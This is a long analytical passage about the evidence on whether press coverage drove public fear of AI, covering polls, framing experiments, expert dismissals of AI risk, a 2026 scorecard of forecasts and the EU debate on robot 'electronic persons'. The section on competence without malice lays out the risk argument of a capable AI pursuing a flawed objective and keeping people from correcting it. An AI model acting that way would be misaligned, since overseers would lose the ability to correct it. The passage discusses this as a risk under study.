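| Americans in spring 2015 who had heard | A lot | A little | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 12% | 53% | 35% |
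| Very or somewhat worried about human existence | 44% | 42% | 47% |
| Very worried | 19% | 14% | 19% |
| Not at all worried | 35% | 25% | 27% |

People who had heard nothing about AI were as worried about it as anyone else. College graduates had heard more and worried less, which might hide an effect of the news. But a rough calculation from the poll's tables suggests that education alone would put worry in the best-informed group at about 41 per cent, against the 44 per cent observed. That group contained only about 120 people, so the difference could easily be chance.

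In 2023 the level of worry was again similar whatever people had heard, although far more had now heard a lot (35 per cent, up from 12). If each group had kept its 2015 level of worry and only the sizes of the groups had changed, the national figure would have been:

0.35 × 44 + 0.52 × 42 + 0.13 × 47 ≈ 43 per cent

The actual figure was 55 per cent, so the spread of AI news did not raise worry by moving people from the uninformed group to the informed one. Worry grew in both groups. The results by age support this. Between the two polls, the share of Americans under 35 who had heard a lot about AI rose from 12 to 45 per cent, the largest increase of any age group, but the share worried about extinction rose only from 42 to 46 per cent. Among people aged 55 and over, the share who were worried rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

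This is the best survey evidence against the claim that press coverage caused the alarm, but it has weaknesses. People are poor judges of how much news they have absorbed, and someone who had "heard nothing" about recent developments may have seen a dozen headlines about killer robots. Worry can also spread from readers to their friends and relatives. And coverage may have frightened some readers while reassuring others, which would explain why the best-informed group had the largest share of people who were not worried at all but matched the uninformed in the share who were very worried.

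Monmouth's wording is another problem. Interviewers described AI to everyone as "computers being able to think for themselves". Before the question on human existence, they also asked about "machines with the ability to think for themselves" and about armed drones that decide which buildings to attack. Even people who had missed every newspaper story therefore heard the press's kind of description minutes before they answered. This may have raised the figure in all three groups and hidden differences between them. A fair test would have given half the sample a plainer definition.

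Ipsos MORI had a milder form of the same problem. Its report describes machine learning as a way of programming a system "to learn from data and self-improve". Surveys meant to record what people already believed about the subject tend to include an explanation of it, and those explanations drew on the same phrases as the headlines.

Across Europe, people who knew more about robots and digital technology usually viewed them more favourably. In 2012, 88 per cent of those with some experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 68 per cent of those without. In 2014 the figures were 82 and 60 per cent. The European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017) also found that people better informed about digital technology tended to trust it more. But enthusiasts seek out both robots and news about them, so their attitude may explain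 their knowledge.

### Famous names as authorities

The warnings of the mid-2010s came in quick succession. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Hawking's interview followed in December, and in January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote on the discussion site Reddit that he was "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence". Monmouth's first poll began two months later.

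In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), the sociologist of technology Vassilis Galanos examined statements about AI from 2014 to 2018 by figures such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Hawking was a physicist, Musk built cars and rockets, and Gates had made his name in software long before deep learning. Galanos argues that their prestige in other fields led audiences to treat them as authorities on AI. Musk's frequent appearance in British articles about AI is consistent with this account.

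Galanos's argument offers another explanation for any alarm that the press spread. Readers may have worried because Stephen Hawking said that AI could end the human race. If so, a reporter who quoted him accurately would have had the same effect as one who embellished, and correcting "taught itself" to "was trained" would have changed nothing. But Galanos studied public statements, not readers, and so could not show how much the warnings frightened anyone. In a spring 2015 Monmouth poll, 30 per cent of Americans said they had not heard the term "artificial intelligence".

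A lack of credentials also doesn't make a warning wrong. Some AI specialists shared the concern, including Stuart Russell, who helped make *Slaughterbots*. The argument about an intelligence explosion came from I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing.

### Hopeful and fearful versions of one article

Experiments can test whether coverage changes opinions, which surveys alone cannot do. A researcher randomly assigns people to read different versions of a text, then compares their opinions. Because the assignment is random, films and famous people should influence each group about equally.

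In her University of Delaware master's thesis, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) tested two frames she had found to be common in the news. One presents AI as social progress, and the other as a Pandora's box, a science running out of control. She edited a *New York Times* article about software that reads human emotions into four versions, with the hopeful frame, the fearful frame, both, or neither. In March 2018, students in communication courses each read one version and answered questions about their feelings and opinions, including Monmouth's question about the human race.

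The frames had almost no effect. Students who read the fearful version were not measurably more afraid of AI than the others, and did not think it more dangerous. The only statistically significant result was that students who read an article containing both frames felt more hope and enthusiasm than the frames' separate effects would predict (p = 0.03). Obozintsev suggested that students who already had fears about AI found the good news more believable when the article also described the dangers.

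That explanation may be right, but the result is probably due to chance. She measured 12 outcomes and ran three tests on each, 36 in all. At the usual threshold, about two of 36 tests will look significant even if the articles have no effect, and she found one. The thesis also reports 176 participants, but its statistical tests imply 184.

The lack of an effect on fear is not strong evidence either. With about 90 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. Gnambs and Appel cite a review in which deliberate attempts to change attitudes moved them by about 0.22 standard deviations on average and rarely by more than 0.33. To detect an effect of 0.22 reliably, Obozintsev would have needed about 650 students across the two groups being compared. She also did not check whether the students had read the article.

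The fearful version was mild, too. It warned that insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed and that employers might reprimand bored staff. A reader could take these worries about privacy and power seriously without imagining a machine that escapes control. Obozintsev acknowledged that a more controversial article might have had a stronger effect.

In an open question, she asked students what they thought of when they heard about AI. Most answers expressed concern about a threat to humanity, whichever version the student had read. Students wrote "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies" after reading an article about emotion-sensing gadgets. They had formed their picture of AI before the experiment, much of it from films, but newspapers helped to reinforce it. Of the 64 news stories she sampled from 2007 to 2017, nine mentioned a fictional AI, and five of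 those used the fearful frame.

### Wording, credit and trust

Two other experiments changed how a text described a machine, which is closer to what the headlines did. An auction prompted the first. In October 2018 Christie's in New York sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurred portrait of a man in a dark coat, for 432,500 dollars, more than 40 times its highest estimate. Obvious, a group of three young Frenchmen, had produced it with a neural network trained on about 15,000 historical portraits, using code that Robbie Barrat, a teenage programmer, had put online. Before any reporter could claim that the machine had worked independently, Christie's did so itself, telling its readers that the picture "is not the product of a human mind".

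Ziv Epstein and three colleagues used the sale as the starting point for *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020). They found that people differ widely in how human-like they consider such a system. Those who saw it as more human-like held the system itself more responsible and divided the credit differently among the people involved. The researchers then described the AI to some participants as a tool that people used and to others as an agent that acted. The agent wording made the system seem more human-like, which changed how much responsibility participants gave to the artist and to the makers of the software.

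This experimental result supports Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint that such language hides the people behind a system. But the effect is on how people assign responsibility, and someone who credits a program with a painting does not necessarily fear the program.

The second experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) by Nanna Inie and three colleagues, measured trust. They sorted human-like wording into four kinds: words that give a system a mind, give it agency, compare it with living things, or make it a partner in communication. They wrote descriptions of fictitious products with and without such wording, and randomly assigned 954 people to see one version or the other. Overall, people were no more likely to trust a product described in human terms. The kind of product mattered more, and participants' comments often weighed how much was at stake if it failed.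 Age was the only personal characteristic associated with preferring one style.

Inie and her colleagues found no overall difference, but that result can hide opposite effects, with human-like words raising trust in one product and lowering it in another. They thought that "anthropomorphism" covers several things that affect groups differently. In a 2019 survey by American insurers, the name "Autopilot" did lead more drivers to think they could take their hands off the wheel. The name may have had more effect because it implied a specific ability, steering without the driver, while saying that a program "understands" its user implies nothing so definite.

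### Headlines about extinction

The largest experiments examined the content of warnings about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three with 10,800 participants in all and published them as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from reporting only the most striking of many results, as the Delaware study could have done. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, drew attention to its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits.

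Reading headlines about catastrophe was enough to increase people's concern about it. This is the clearest evidence that news can raise this kind of alarm. But concern about present harms, such as bias and false information, did not fall, and it was much greater than concern about catastrophe whichever headlines people had read. These results do not support the common charge that talk of extinction takes attention away from other risks.

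The experiments took place after ChatGPT, among people who already had views about AI. Someone in 2014 who had never thought about the subject might have been swayed more by a first headline, or might have dismissed it as science fiction. The headlines also stated a danger explicitly, so the experiments do not show how readers respond to a cheerful article about a chess program that mentions it taught itself to play.

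### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments compared "the program taught itself" with "engineers trained the program" and then asked readers whether they feared losing control of AI. Epstein's team came closest on the wording but measured credit and responsibility. Hoes and Gilardi measured fear but varied the risk described rather than the wording. The claim that the descriptions of the 2010s caused public alarm depends on a link between wording and fear that none of these experiments tested.

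The wider literature also has few studies that could show whether coverage shaped public beliefs. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and 2025. Nearly 60 per cent were surveys, 12.4 per cent (about 31) were survey experiments, and 3.2 per cent (about eight) were analyses of news media. Almost none of the studies that collected data examined artificial general intelligence, the subject of the most alarming coverage.

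Newspapers often ran a *Terminator* skull above a sober text, but Obozintsev changed only the words. James Bingaman and colleagues added images to the same hopeful and fearful frames in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) and measured support for AI. Like the others, they measured how participants responded to material they had just seen.

The most serious omission is time. Newspaper readers in the 2010s met these phrases repeatedly for years, while participants in an experiment met them in one sitting. Repetition could make the effect larger or smaller. In the 1970s the communication researcher George Gerbner argued that years of television slowly shape how viewers see the world, and reported that heavy viewers thought it more dangerous than light viewers did. Critics replied that much of the difference disappeared once researchers accounted for factors such as income and neighbourhood.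 By contrast, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) that the effect of a political message usually fades within weeks, and that people who receive competing messages at different times tend to follow the latest one. If the same holds for AI, a reader frightened by the chatbot story in July 2017 could have been calm again by September, unless something else renewed the fear.

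Choosing between these accounts would take a long experiment. Researchers could, for instance, recruit several thousand regular readers, use software to change the wording of AI headlines for half of them, and survey everyone monthly for a year or two. Such a study could measure the effect of wording in today's coverage, but its results would carry over poorly to 2012 or 2017, when most readers had never used a chatbot and could not check headlines against their own experience.

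## Exaggerated coverage as a reason to dismiss the risk

Engineers who knew how the systems in the news worked tended to read the headlines with irritation, and many corrected them. Some went further and took the bad stories as a reason not to worry about advanced AI at all. Spelled out, that argument has four lines:

1. The press says that machines are about to turn on us.
2. The machines in the news do nothing of the kind.
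3. So worry about advanced AI comes from fiction and the press.
4. So we can set it aside.

Few people said all four. Most said one or two and left their audience to supply the rest.

### Who argued this way

Seventeen specialists wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Contrary to "the more fantastic predictions for AI in the popular press," they saw "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. They wrote that nobody had built a machine with lasting goals and intent of its own, and that nobody was likely to do so soon. They called the frightening machines of films and novels fictional, and thought a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible. They also worried that fear of AI could slow research or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making AI safe.

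Two years later, Barbara Grosz, who had chaired the project's committee, and Peter Stone, who had chaired the panel, explained the panel's approach in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (Grosz and Stone, 2018). The panel had deliberately given little weight to views it thought too hopeful or too gloomy, although the popular press was full of both. Grosz and Stone also warned readers not to infer one skill from another. People assume that software able to drive a car should be able to fold laundry, but the two tasks need quite different methods. They wrote that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction".

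Andrew Ng, who had led Google's cat project with Jeff Dean and by early 2015 was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the most quoted remark. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said both might become serious problems hundreds of years from now, and he did not know how to work on them productively today. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported the comparison again from a conference on 9 March 2016, the day AlphaGo won its first game against Lee Sedol.

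The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives an annual Luddite Award to the year's worst anti-technology idea. ITIF (2016) announced that "alarmists touting an AI apocalypse" had won for 2015 with 27 per cent of a public vote. The other nine nominees included campaigners for a ban on killer robots. Robert Atkinson, the foundation's president, named Musk and Hawking and complained that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" spooked policymakers and the public, which would erode support for research. Gizmodo objected that the open letter behind the complaint had asked for oversight so that society could benefit from AI. Investment in AI grew enormously over the following decade despite the warnings.

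In July 2017, Elon Musk told American state governors that AI was "the greatest risk" civilisation faced. When a viewer of a live broadcast asked Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about Musk's fears, Zuckerberg said that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were negative and in some ways "pretty irresponsible" (World Economic Forum, 2017). He added that AI would save lives by making cars safer. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited". Zuckerberg then mentioned an award for one of Facebook's AI papers, apparently as an answer (Fortune, 2017). The award showed that his researchers understood the systems of 2017, but Musk had been talking about later ones. Four days after Musk's tweet, the sensational version of the chatbot story began to spread, and Facebook had a new example of nonsense about AI to correct.

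### How the premises hold up

Some outlets told readers that machines were about to turn on them, as the Skynet headlines show. But few of the newspaper articles that Chuan and colleagues coded were mainly about threats, and the best-known warnings were vaguer about dates than the coverage suggested. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, made the fullest case for concern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, opened an article about him by asking whether readers would live long enough "to be enslaved by super-intelligent artificial intelligence", and reported that he had often made headlines by predicting that they might. The same article quoted him saying that we have "little idea when the detonation will occur".

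The claim about existing machines was true in the 2010s. The cat network, the chess program and Facebook's bots had no intention of harming anyone, and Ng and the Stanford panel understood this better than most reporters did.

Mathematicians raised the risk decades before the coverage of the 2010s. Alan Turing raised the possibility of machines taking control before 1960. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, wrote about machines with the wrong objectives in 1960, and I. J. Good published his argument about an intelligence explosion in 1965. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists working researchers who took the risk seriously, among them David McAllester, whose ideas influenced the chess computer Deep Blue. Films seem to have supplied much of the public's picture of the risk, as the "Skynet" answers in Obozintsev's experiment suggest, but the argument for it did not come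 from fiction or the press.

The risk could be real even if everyone worried about it had got the idea from a novel. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which the physicist Leo Szilard read in 1932, a year before he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that made such bombs possible.

False stories about a danger do not show that there is no danger. Suppose a reader starts out giving the danger a 10 per cent chance. Tabloids would print killer-robot stories whether or not the danger was real, because the stories sell, so a new one is no evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 10. If headlines have pushed the estimate up to 30 and an engineer then debunks them, it should return to 10. Dropping to zero would mean treating the tabloids as reliably wrong, which would make their stories strong evidence against the danger.

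Debunking a story weakens any forecast that relies on it. Anyone who expected a machine takeover because two bargaining chatbots had supposedly invented a secret language lost that reason in August 2017, when the story was debunked. But Good's and Bostrom's arguments concern machines that nobody had built, so the false report does not weaken those arguments.

### The record of failed forecasts

AI researchers had a better reason for doubt than bad journalism, because their field had a history of overoptimistic forecasts and lost funding. Rosenblatt forecast in 1958 that perceptrons would translate speech instantly. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. A hostile report to the British government in 1973 led to deep cuts in university AI research, and the market for expert systems, programs built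 from hand-written rules, collapsed in the late 1980s. Researchers call these slumps AI winters, and they feared another. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, Yoshua Bengio worried that "fear-mongering" might turn away investors and students, or even lead violent people who believed it to target researchers.

The record of missed predictions is a good reason to doubt the next confident date for human-level machines, but it is much weaker evidence that they will never arrive. Any technology that arrives later than predicted has a similar record.

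Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had sat on the Stanford panel, made this argument most carefully in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, an October 2017 essay. Several of his points concern how people read news about AI. When software labels a photograph as people playing frisbee in a park, readers assume it has the general knowledge of a person who could do the same, such as what shape a frisbee is. The word "learning" covers many different abilities, but readers who hear that a machine has learned something imagine it learned the way a person would.

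Others argued directly about the future. Brooks complained that when people imagine a technology so far ahead of ours that nobody knows its limits, nobody can refute claims about it. He also thought that Hollywood plots change one thing and leave the rest of the world the same. He argued that people would have lived with weaker, less hostile machines and adapted to them long before anyone built a hostile superintelligence.

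His complaint about limitless machines also counts against his own position, since someone who cannot state a future system's limits cannot rely on them for safety. His point about adaptation is stronger. It gives a reason to expect warnings, though it assumes that people will act on them and that weaker machines will fail in the same ways as stronger ones.

### One survey, two readings

Oren Etzioni, another member of the Stanford panel and the head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with data. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent 193 of its fellows a single question on his behalf, and 80 answered. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would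 achieve it.

| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in September 2016 under a headline saying that the experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He told Carmichael (2016), in *The Beginner's Guide to the A.I. Apocalypse, 2016 Edition*, that 92.5 per cent of respondents either put superintelligence more than 25 years away or ruled it out. He counted anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

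Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the experts whether superintelligence was a threat. Combining the answers that gave a time frame shows that 75 per cent of the experts expected superintelligence to arrive. Russell had taken part and ticked "more than 25 years", and was surprised to be counted among the unworried. He and Dafoe wrote that most people would not ignore climate change just because its worst effects were decades away.

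Russell and Dafoe were right about what the survey could show. Its largest category was also too wide to be useful, since it grouped 2042 with 2500. Carmichael reports that many respondents would have chosen "several centuries" if the form had allowed it. That option would have made the answers more sceptical, but it would still not have shown whether respondents thought the machine was dangerous.

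As evidence of danger, Russell and Dafoe cited a survey that Bostrom himself had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. More than half of the most-cited AI researchers who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. The question was better, but the sample was smaller. Only 29 of the 100 people invited answered, so "more than half" means about 15 people. On average, the 29 put the chance of a good outcome at 60 per cent and a bad one at 21 per cent, figures that an optimist could quote just as fairly.

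The invitation may also have affected who replied. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter, which said the results would go into Bostrom's forthcoming book. In it, the two men urged people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided", so they had seen the problem. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had summarised the survey as showing a strong expectation that such machines would come this century and great uncertainty about when.

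Russell and Dafoe also answered the optimism that Zuckerberg would voice a year later. They wrote that engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring the benefits of cheap electricity. To warn against confident dismissal, they cited Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who on 11 September 1933 called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Szilard thought of the chain reaction within a day. The case shows that an expert's certainty is a poor safeguard, but not how often such dismissals fail, because they picked it for being embarrassing.

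Etzioni was friendlier in his response than in his article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He had already told Carmichael that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years. By then the two sides were arguing mainly about whether a danger that far off was worth working on now.

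### Competence without malice

Ng doubted that software would "turn evil", and the Stanford panel found no machine with intent. Russell and Dafoe were not worried about either. The risk, as they described it, came from setting loose a process that is better at reaching its objective than the people who wrote the objective are at foreseeing the results. Wiener had put the problem clearly in 1960. Its steps are these:

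1. A system pursues the objective that people gave it.
2. People leave something they value out of that objective.
3. A more capable system finds more ways to raise its score at the expense of what they left out.
4. If it can also keep people from correcting it, the loss may be permanent.

Facebook's bots illustrated the first half of the argument for AI risk when they drifted from English, and the researchers corrected them by changing the training. The argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious, hate people or have a robot body. A sceptic can still dispute it, either by doubting that any machine will be able to resist correction or by trusting engineers to fix such problems while the systems are weak.

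The Future of Life Institute made the same distinction on a page of common myths about advanced AI, published around 2016. It listed AI "turning evil" and AI becoming conscious as mythical worries, and a competent system whose goals do not match ours as the real one. It also rejected the idea that only Luddites were concerned, and blamed the press for illustrating such stories with armed, evil-looking robots. Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the institute, agreed with Etzioni on Seattle radio that *The Terminator* was a poor guide, according to KUOW. The people who warned about AI therefore had as much reason to complain about the coverage as those who dismissed the risk, because it had replaced their argument with one that was easier to refute.

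This does not necessarily refute Ng's comparison with Mars, because he also claimed that nobody could do useful work on the problem yet. Russell answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars with no thought for what they would breathe when they got there. Which comparison fits depends on how far off advanced AI is and whether early safety work will apply to it.

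### The distraction argument

Another objection is that, although the distant danger may be real, attention to it distracts from present harms. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made this argument in the *New York Times* in June 2016. She wrote that warnings from Musk and Bostrom had drawn millions of dollars and many conferences, but that "this hand-wringing is a distraction" from problems AI was already causing. Her examples included Google software that had labelled photographs of black people as gorillas, and a program used in American courts that wrongly marked black defendants as likely reoffenders about twice as often as white ones. She thought it was no accident that the loudest voices about superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, whom such systems seldom harmed.

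Others made different complaints about the alarm. In 2017, Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that hype about evil AI was covering up job losses. Atkinson similarly argued that alarm distracted people from AI's benefits. An essay in The Conversation argued that talk of doom flatters technology leaders by letting them imagine that history depends on them, and that it brings funding to those who research it. More recently, an essay in Noema accepted that extinction by a rogue AI was not impossible but found it more constructive to debate problems that people could already examine.

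Crawford's examples of harm were real, but Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments did not show that fear of extinction reduced readers' concern about such harms. Those experiments measured what people worried about, whereas Crawford was complaining mainly about money and conferences, which can shift without any change in public opinion. Chuan and colleagues found that newspapers described present harms more concretely than extinction.

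Surveys of researchers can mislead in the same way Etzioni's did. Karanam, of University College London, contrasts "doomer" headlines with a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, whose answers told "a very different story". The team asked respondents what worried them most, but someone who names false information first may still think extinction is a serious possibility.

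### The timing claims in 2026

Most of the dismissals relied on the risk being far off, and enough time has passed to test some of them. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence was two to three years away, which means late 2028 or 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years. His co-founder Shane Legg gives roughly even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Legg uses that term for a lower bar, an agent that can do the mental tasks people typically can. He was already giving such odds in 2011, when they sounded eccentric.

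Both men lead a laboratory that gains from such expectations, and other forecasters expect AGI later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares the claims with a survey of experts and skilled forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May. Their median date for AGI was 2050, but under a strict definition that required AI to beat the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

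The most prominent AI predictions have a poor record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five forecasts by September and counted one success. One of the four failures was a forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, so the forecast missed by about a year. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that over the past 18 months the general public and skilled forecasters had underestimated AI progress, AI experts had somewhat underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. What the leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast slipped by the same factor of up to three, AGI would arrive by 2035.

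Against this, the claims of the 2010s stand as follows.

| Claim | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ng, 2015: dangerous AI is hundreds of years off, if not thousands | Aged worst. Even the cautious panel's median for AGI is 24 years away |
| Stanford panel, 2016: no imminent threat to humankind | Sound for the years just after 2016, and Russell agreed with it at the time |
| Stanford panel, 2016: self-driving transport will soon be commonplace | Too hopeful. Driverless taxis run in some cities, but most people still drive |
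| Grosz and Stone, 2018: general-purpose AI remains science fiction | Overtaken by general-purpose language models |
| Etzioni, 2016: superintelligence is beyond the foreseeable horizon | Unsettled, but he treated 25 years as too far to plan for, and 10 have gone |
| Future of Life Institute, about 2016: superintelligence is at least decades away | In doubt, though the institute wanted people to use those decades |
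| Brooks, 2017: weaker machines will come first, and new technology spreads slowly | Right about the order and about cars, wrong about chatbots |

Etzioni offered his own test in 2016, when he told Carmichael that several thousand teams had tried to build a program to pass the multiple-choice part of a New York science exam for 13-year-olds, and that none had scored above 60 per cent. Three years later his own institute's program, Aristo, scored above 90 per cent. Bengio changed his view more than anyone else on the list. In May 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

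The criticisms of the press have held up better than the forecasts. On 27 November 2026, VentureBeat published *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), with a headline asking whether the Singularity was upon us and a picture of a chrome humanoid robot holding open a doorway to the galaxy. Beneath the headline, VentureBeat answered that it was not and that human researchers still set the agenda. The news was significant without the exaggeration, since AI had that month helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been unable to prove for 167 years.

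## How the descriptions entered early AI policy

Governments began to write at length about AI in 2016 and 2017, while reporters were covering AlphaGo, self-driving cars and Facebook's chatbots. Officials must have seen some of those stories. It is harder to show that the stories changed what officials wrote, because they also heard from researchers and companies, watched popular films and followed what rival countries were doing.

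Four kinds of evidence can support a claim of influence. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it looks like | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | A policy text uses "autonomous" or "self-learning", as the press did | Engineers used the same words |
| Citation | The drafters mention a news story, a film or a novel | They may mention it for decoration, or to reject it |
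| Testimony | People who took part say that coverage moved them | A dramatic story makes a better speech than a budget plan |
| Timing | The policy follows the coverage closely, and no rival cause explains it | Rival causes are rarely absent |

If a government reacted to an event, such as a program beating a Go champion, or to a famous person's warning, that does not show that phrases like "taught itself" shaped its policy.

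### The European Parliament and "electronic persons"

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, for rules on robots. Members were most concerned with who should pay when a robot causes harm. The first reason they listed refers to Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and the robot of Karel Čapek, the Czech playwright who introduced the word. They brought up Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics only to point out that these cannot be turned into machine code, so they have to apply to designers, producers and operators.

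The members defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence". They added that this autonomy was purely technological and depended on the robot's design, so they were describing operational autonomy. Their criteria for a "smart robot" made self-learning optional but required some physical form, which, read strictly, excluded AlphaGo, Google Translate and all chatbots.

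The resolution became famous for one idea in its section on liability. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. Some robots learn from their own experience and behave in ways that nobody can foresee.
2. Existing rules make people pay for harm that they could have foreseen and avoided.
3. So some harm will have nobody to pay for it.
4. So the law might one day make the robot itself responsible, as an "electronic person".

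The third line does not follow, for a reason the members themselves gave. They acknowledged that the law could hold manufacturers, owners or users strictly liable, which requires proof of the damage and its cause but not of fault. Many countries already hold dog owners strictly liable, and dogs, like robots, learn and can act unexpectedly. An electronic person would also have no money unless people gave it some. The members listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as separate options. Electronic persons were the last of their six options, to be considered only "in the long run" and for the most sophisticated robots. For the time being, they wrote, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

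In a less famous passage of its 2017 resolution on robotics, the European Parliament said that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. It also warned against confusing skills gained through training with skills gained through the robot's "self-learning abilities". But in the systems of the 2010s, self-learning was a form of training. A court that accepted the distinction might have excused a manufacturer on the grounds that its robot had learned the harmful behaviour by itself.

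The evidence for press influence here consists of shared wording and a citation of fiction. The members cited no news story. The timing also weakens the case, since the Parliament's file number dates the procedure to 2015, before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and the vote came five months before the chatbot panic. Earlier legal debate is a good alternative explanation. Lawyers had been discussing legal personhood for AI since at least 1992, when the American scholar Lawrence Solum published a long article about it.

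The influence of policy on journalism is easier to trace. *Robots, AI, and the question of ‘e-persons’* (Szollosy, 2017) describes press coverage after the Parliament's legal affairs committee backed the proposals by 17 votes to 2 in January 2017. The *Daily Mail* said robots must have "kill switches" to prevent "a Terminator-style rise of the machines", and printed three pictures of the Terminator, which the committee had not mentioned. Szollosy, who worked on public engagement at Sheffield Robotics, also blamed the committee, arguing that by introducing robots through Frankenstein and Asimov it had repeated old and inaccurate ideas about them and made public fear worse.

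### The experts' letter of 2018

In March 2018, while the European Commission was drafting its first AI strategy, the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans wrote an open letter against electronic persons. She warned colleagues that the strategy could include legal personality for robots, in a call for signatures reprinted in SIDO Lyon's *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission* (2018). More than 150 experts had signed by the time Euronews (2018) reported on the letter in April. By 8 June there were 257, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), written by one of them.

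The signatories objected to the claim that nobody could prove liability when a self-learning machine did harm. Gizmodo reported that they thought the claim overestimated even the most advanced robots and misunderstood unpredictability and self-learning. They also wrote that it rested on a picture of robots "distorted by Science-Fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements". The Irish Times headline, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, mentioned science fiction but not the press announcements.

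The letter is weak evidence that the press misled the Parliament, though it is often cited as proof. The signatories opposed the resolution and could not testify to what had influenced its drafters. They were right about fiction, which appears in the resolution's opening lines. The quoted passage does not name the "recent" announcements. If the signatories meant the chatbot story of July 2017, or Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot called Sophia that October, those came too late to affect the vote in February of that year.

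The signatory who wrote for RENFORCE Blog had better objections, which concerned the definition of autonomy. One was that it gives no test for whether a computer is "taking decisions", so even the Game of Life, a simple simulation in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, could count. Another was that no robot can be free of external influence if somebody has to build it. By that reasoning people could not be autonomous either, because parents and teachers influence them. The members presumably meant control at the moment of acting.

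The Commission did not propose electronic persons in its April 2018 strategy, and it had shown little interest in the idea before the letter appeared. According to Szollosy, a lawyer at the European Trade Union Institute pointed out in July 2017 that the Commission's three-month deadline to reply had already passed, and thought a law unlikely. In October 2020 the Parliament itself recommended that new liability rules begin by stating that AI systems have no legal personality.

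Scientists made a similar complaint in November 2025, but blamed companies. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that more than 70 of them asked Ursula von der Leyen to retract her remark that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, which they attributed to "AI hype" from technology firms. Given what AI achieved in mathematics during 2026, her forecast now looks more justified than their objection.

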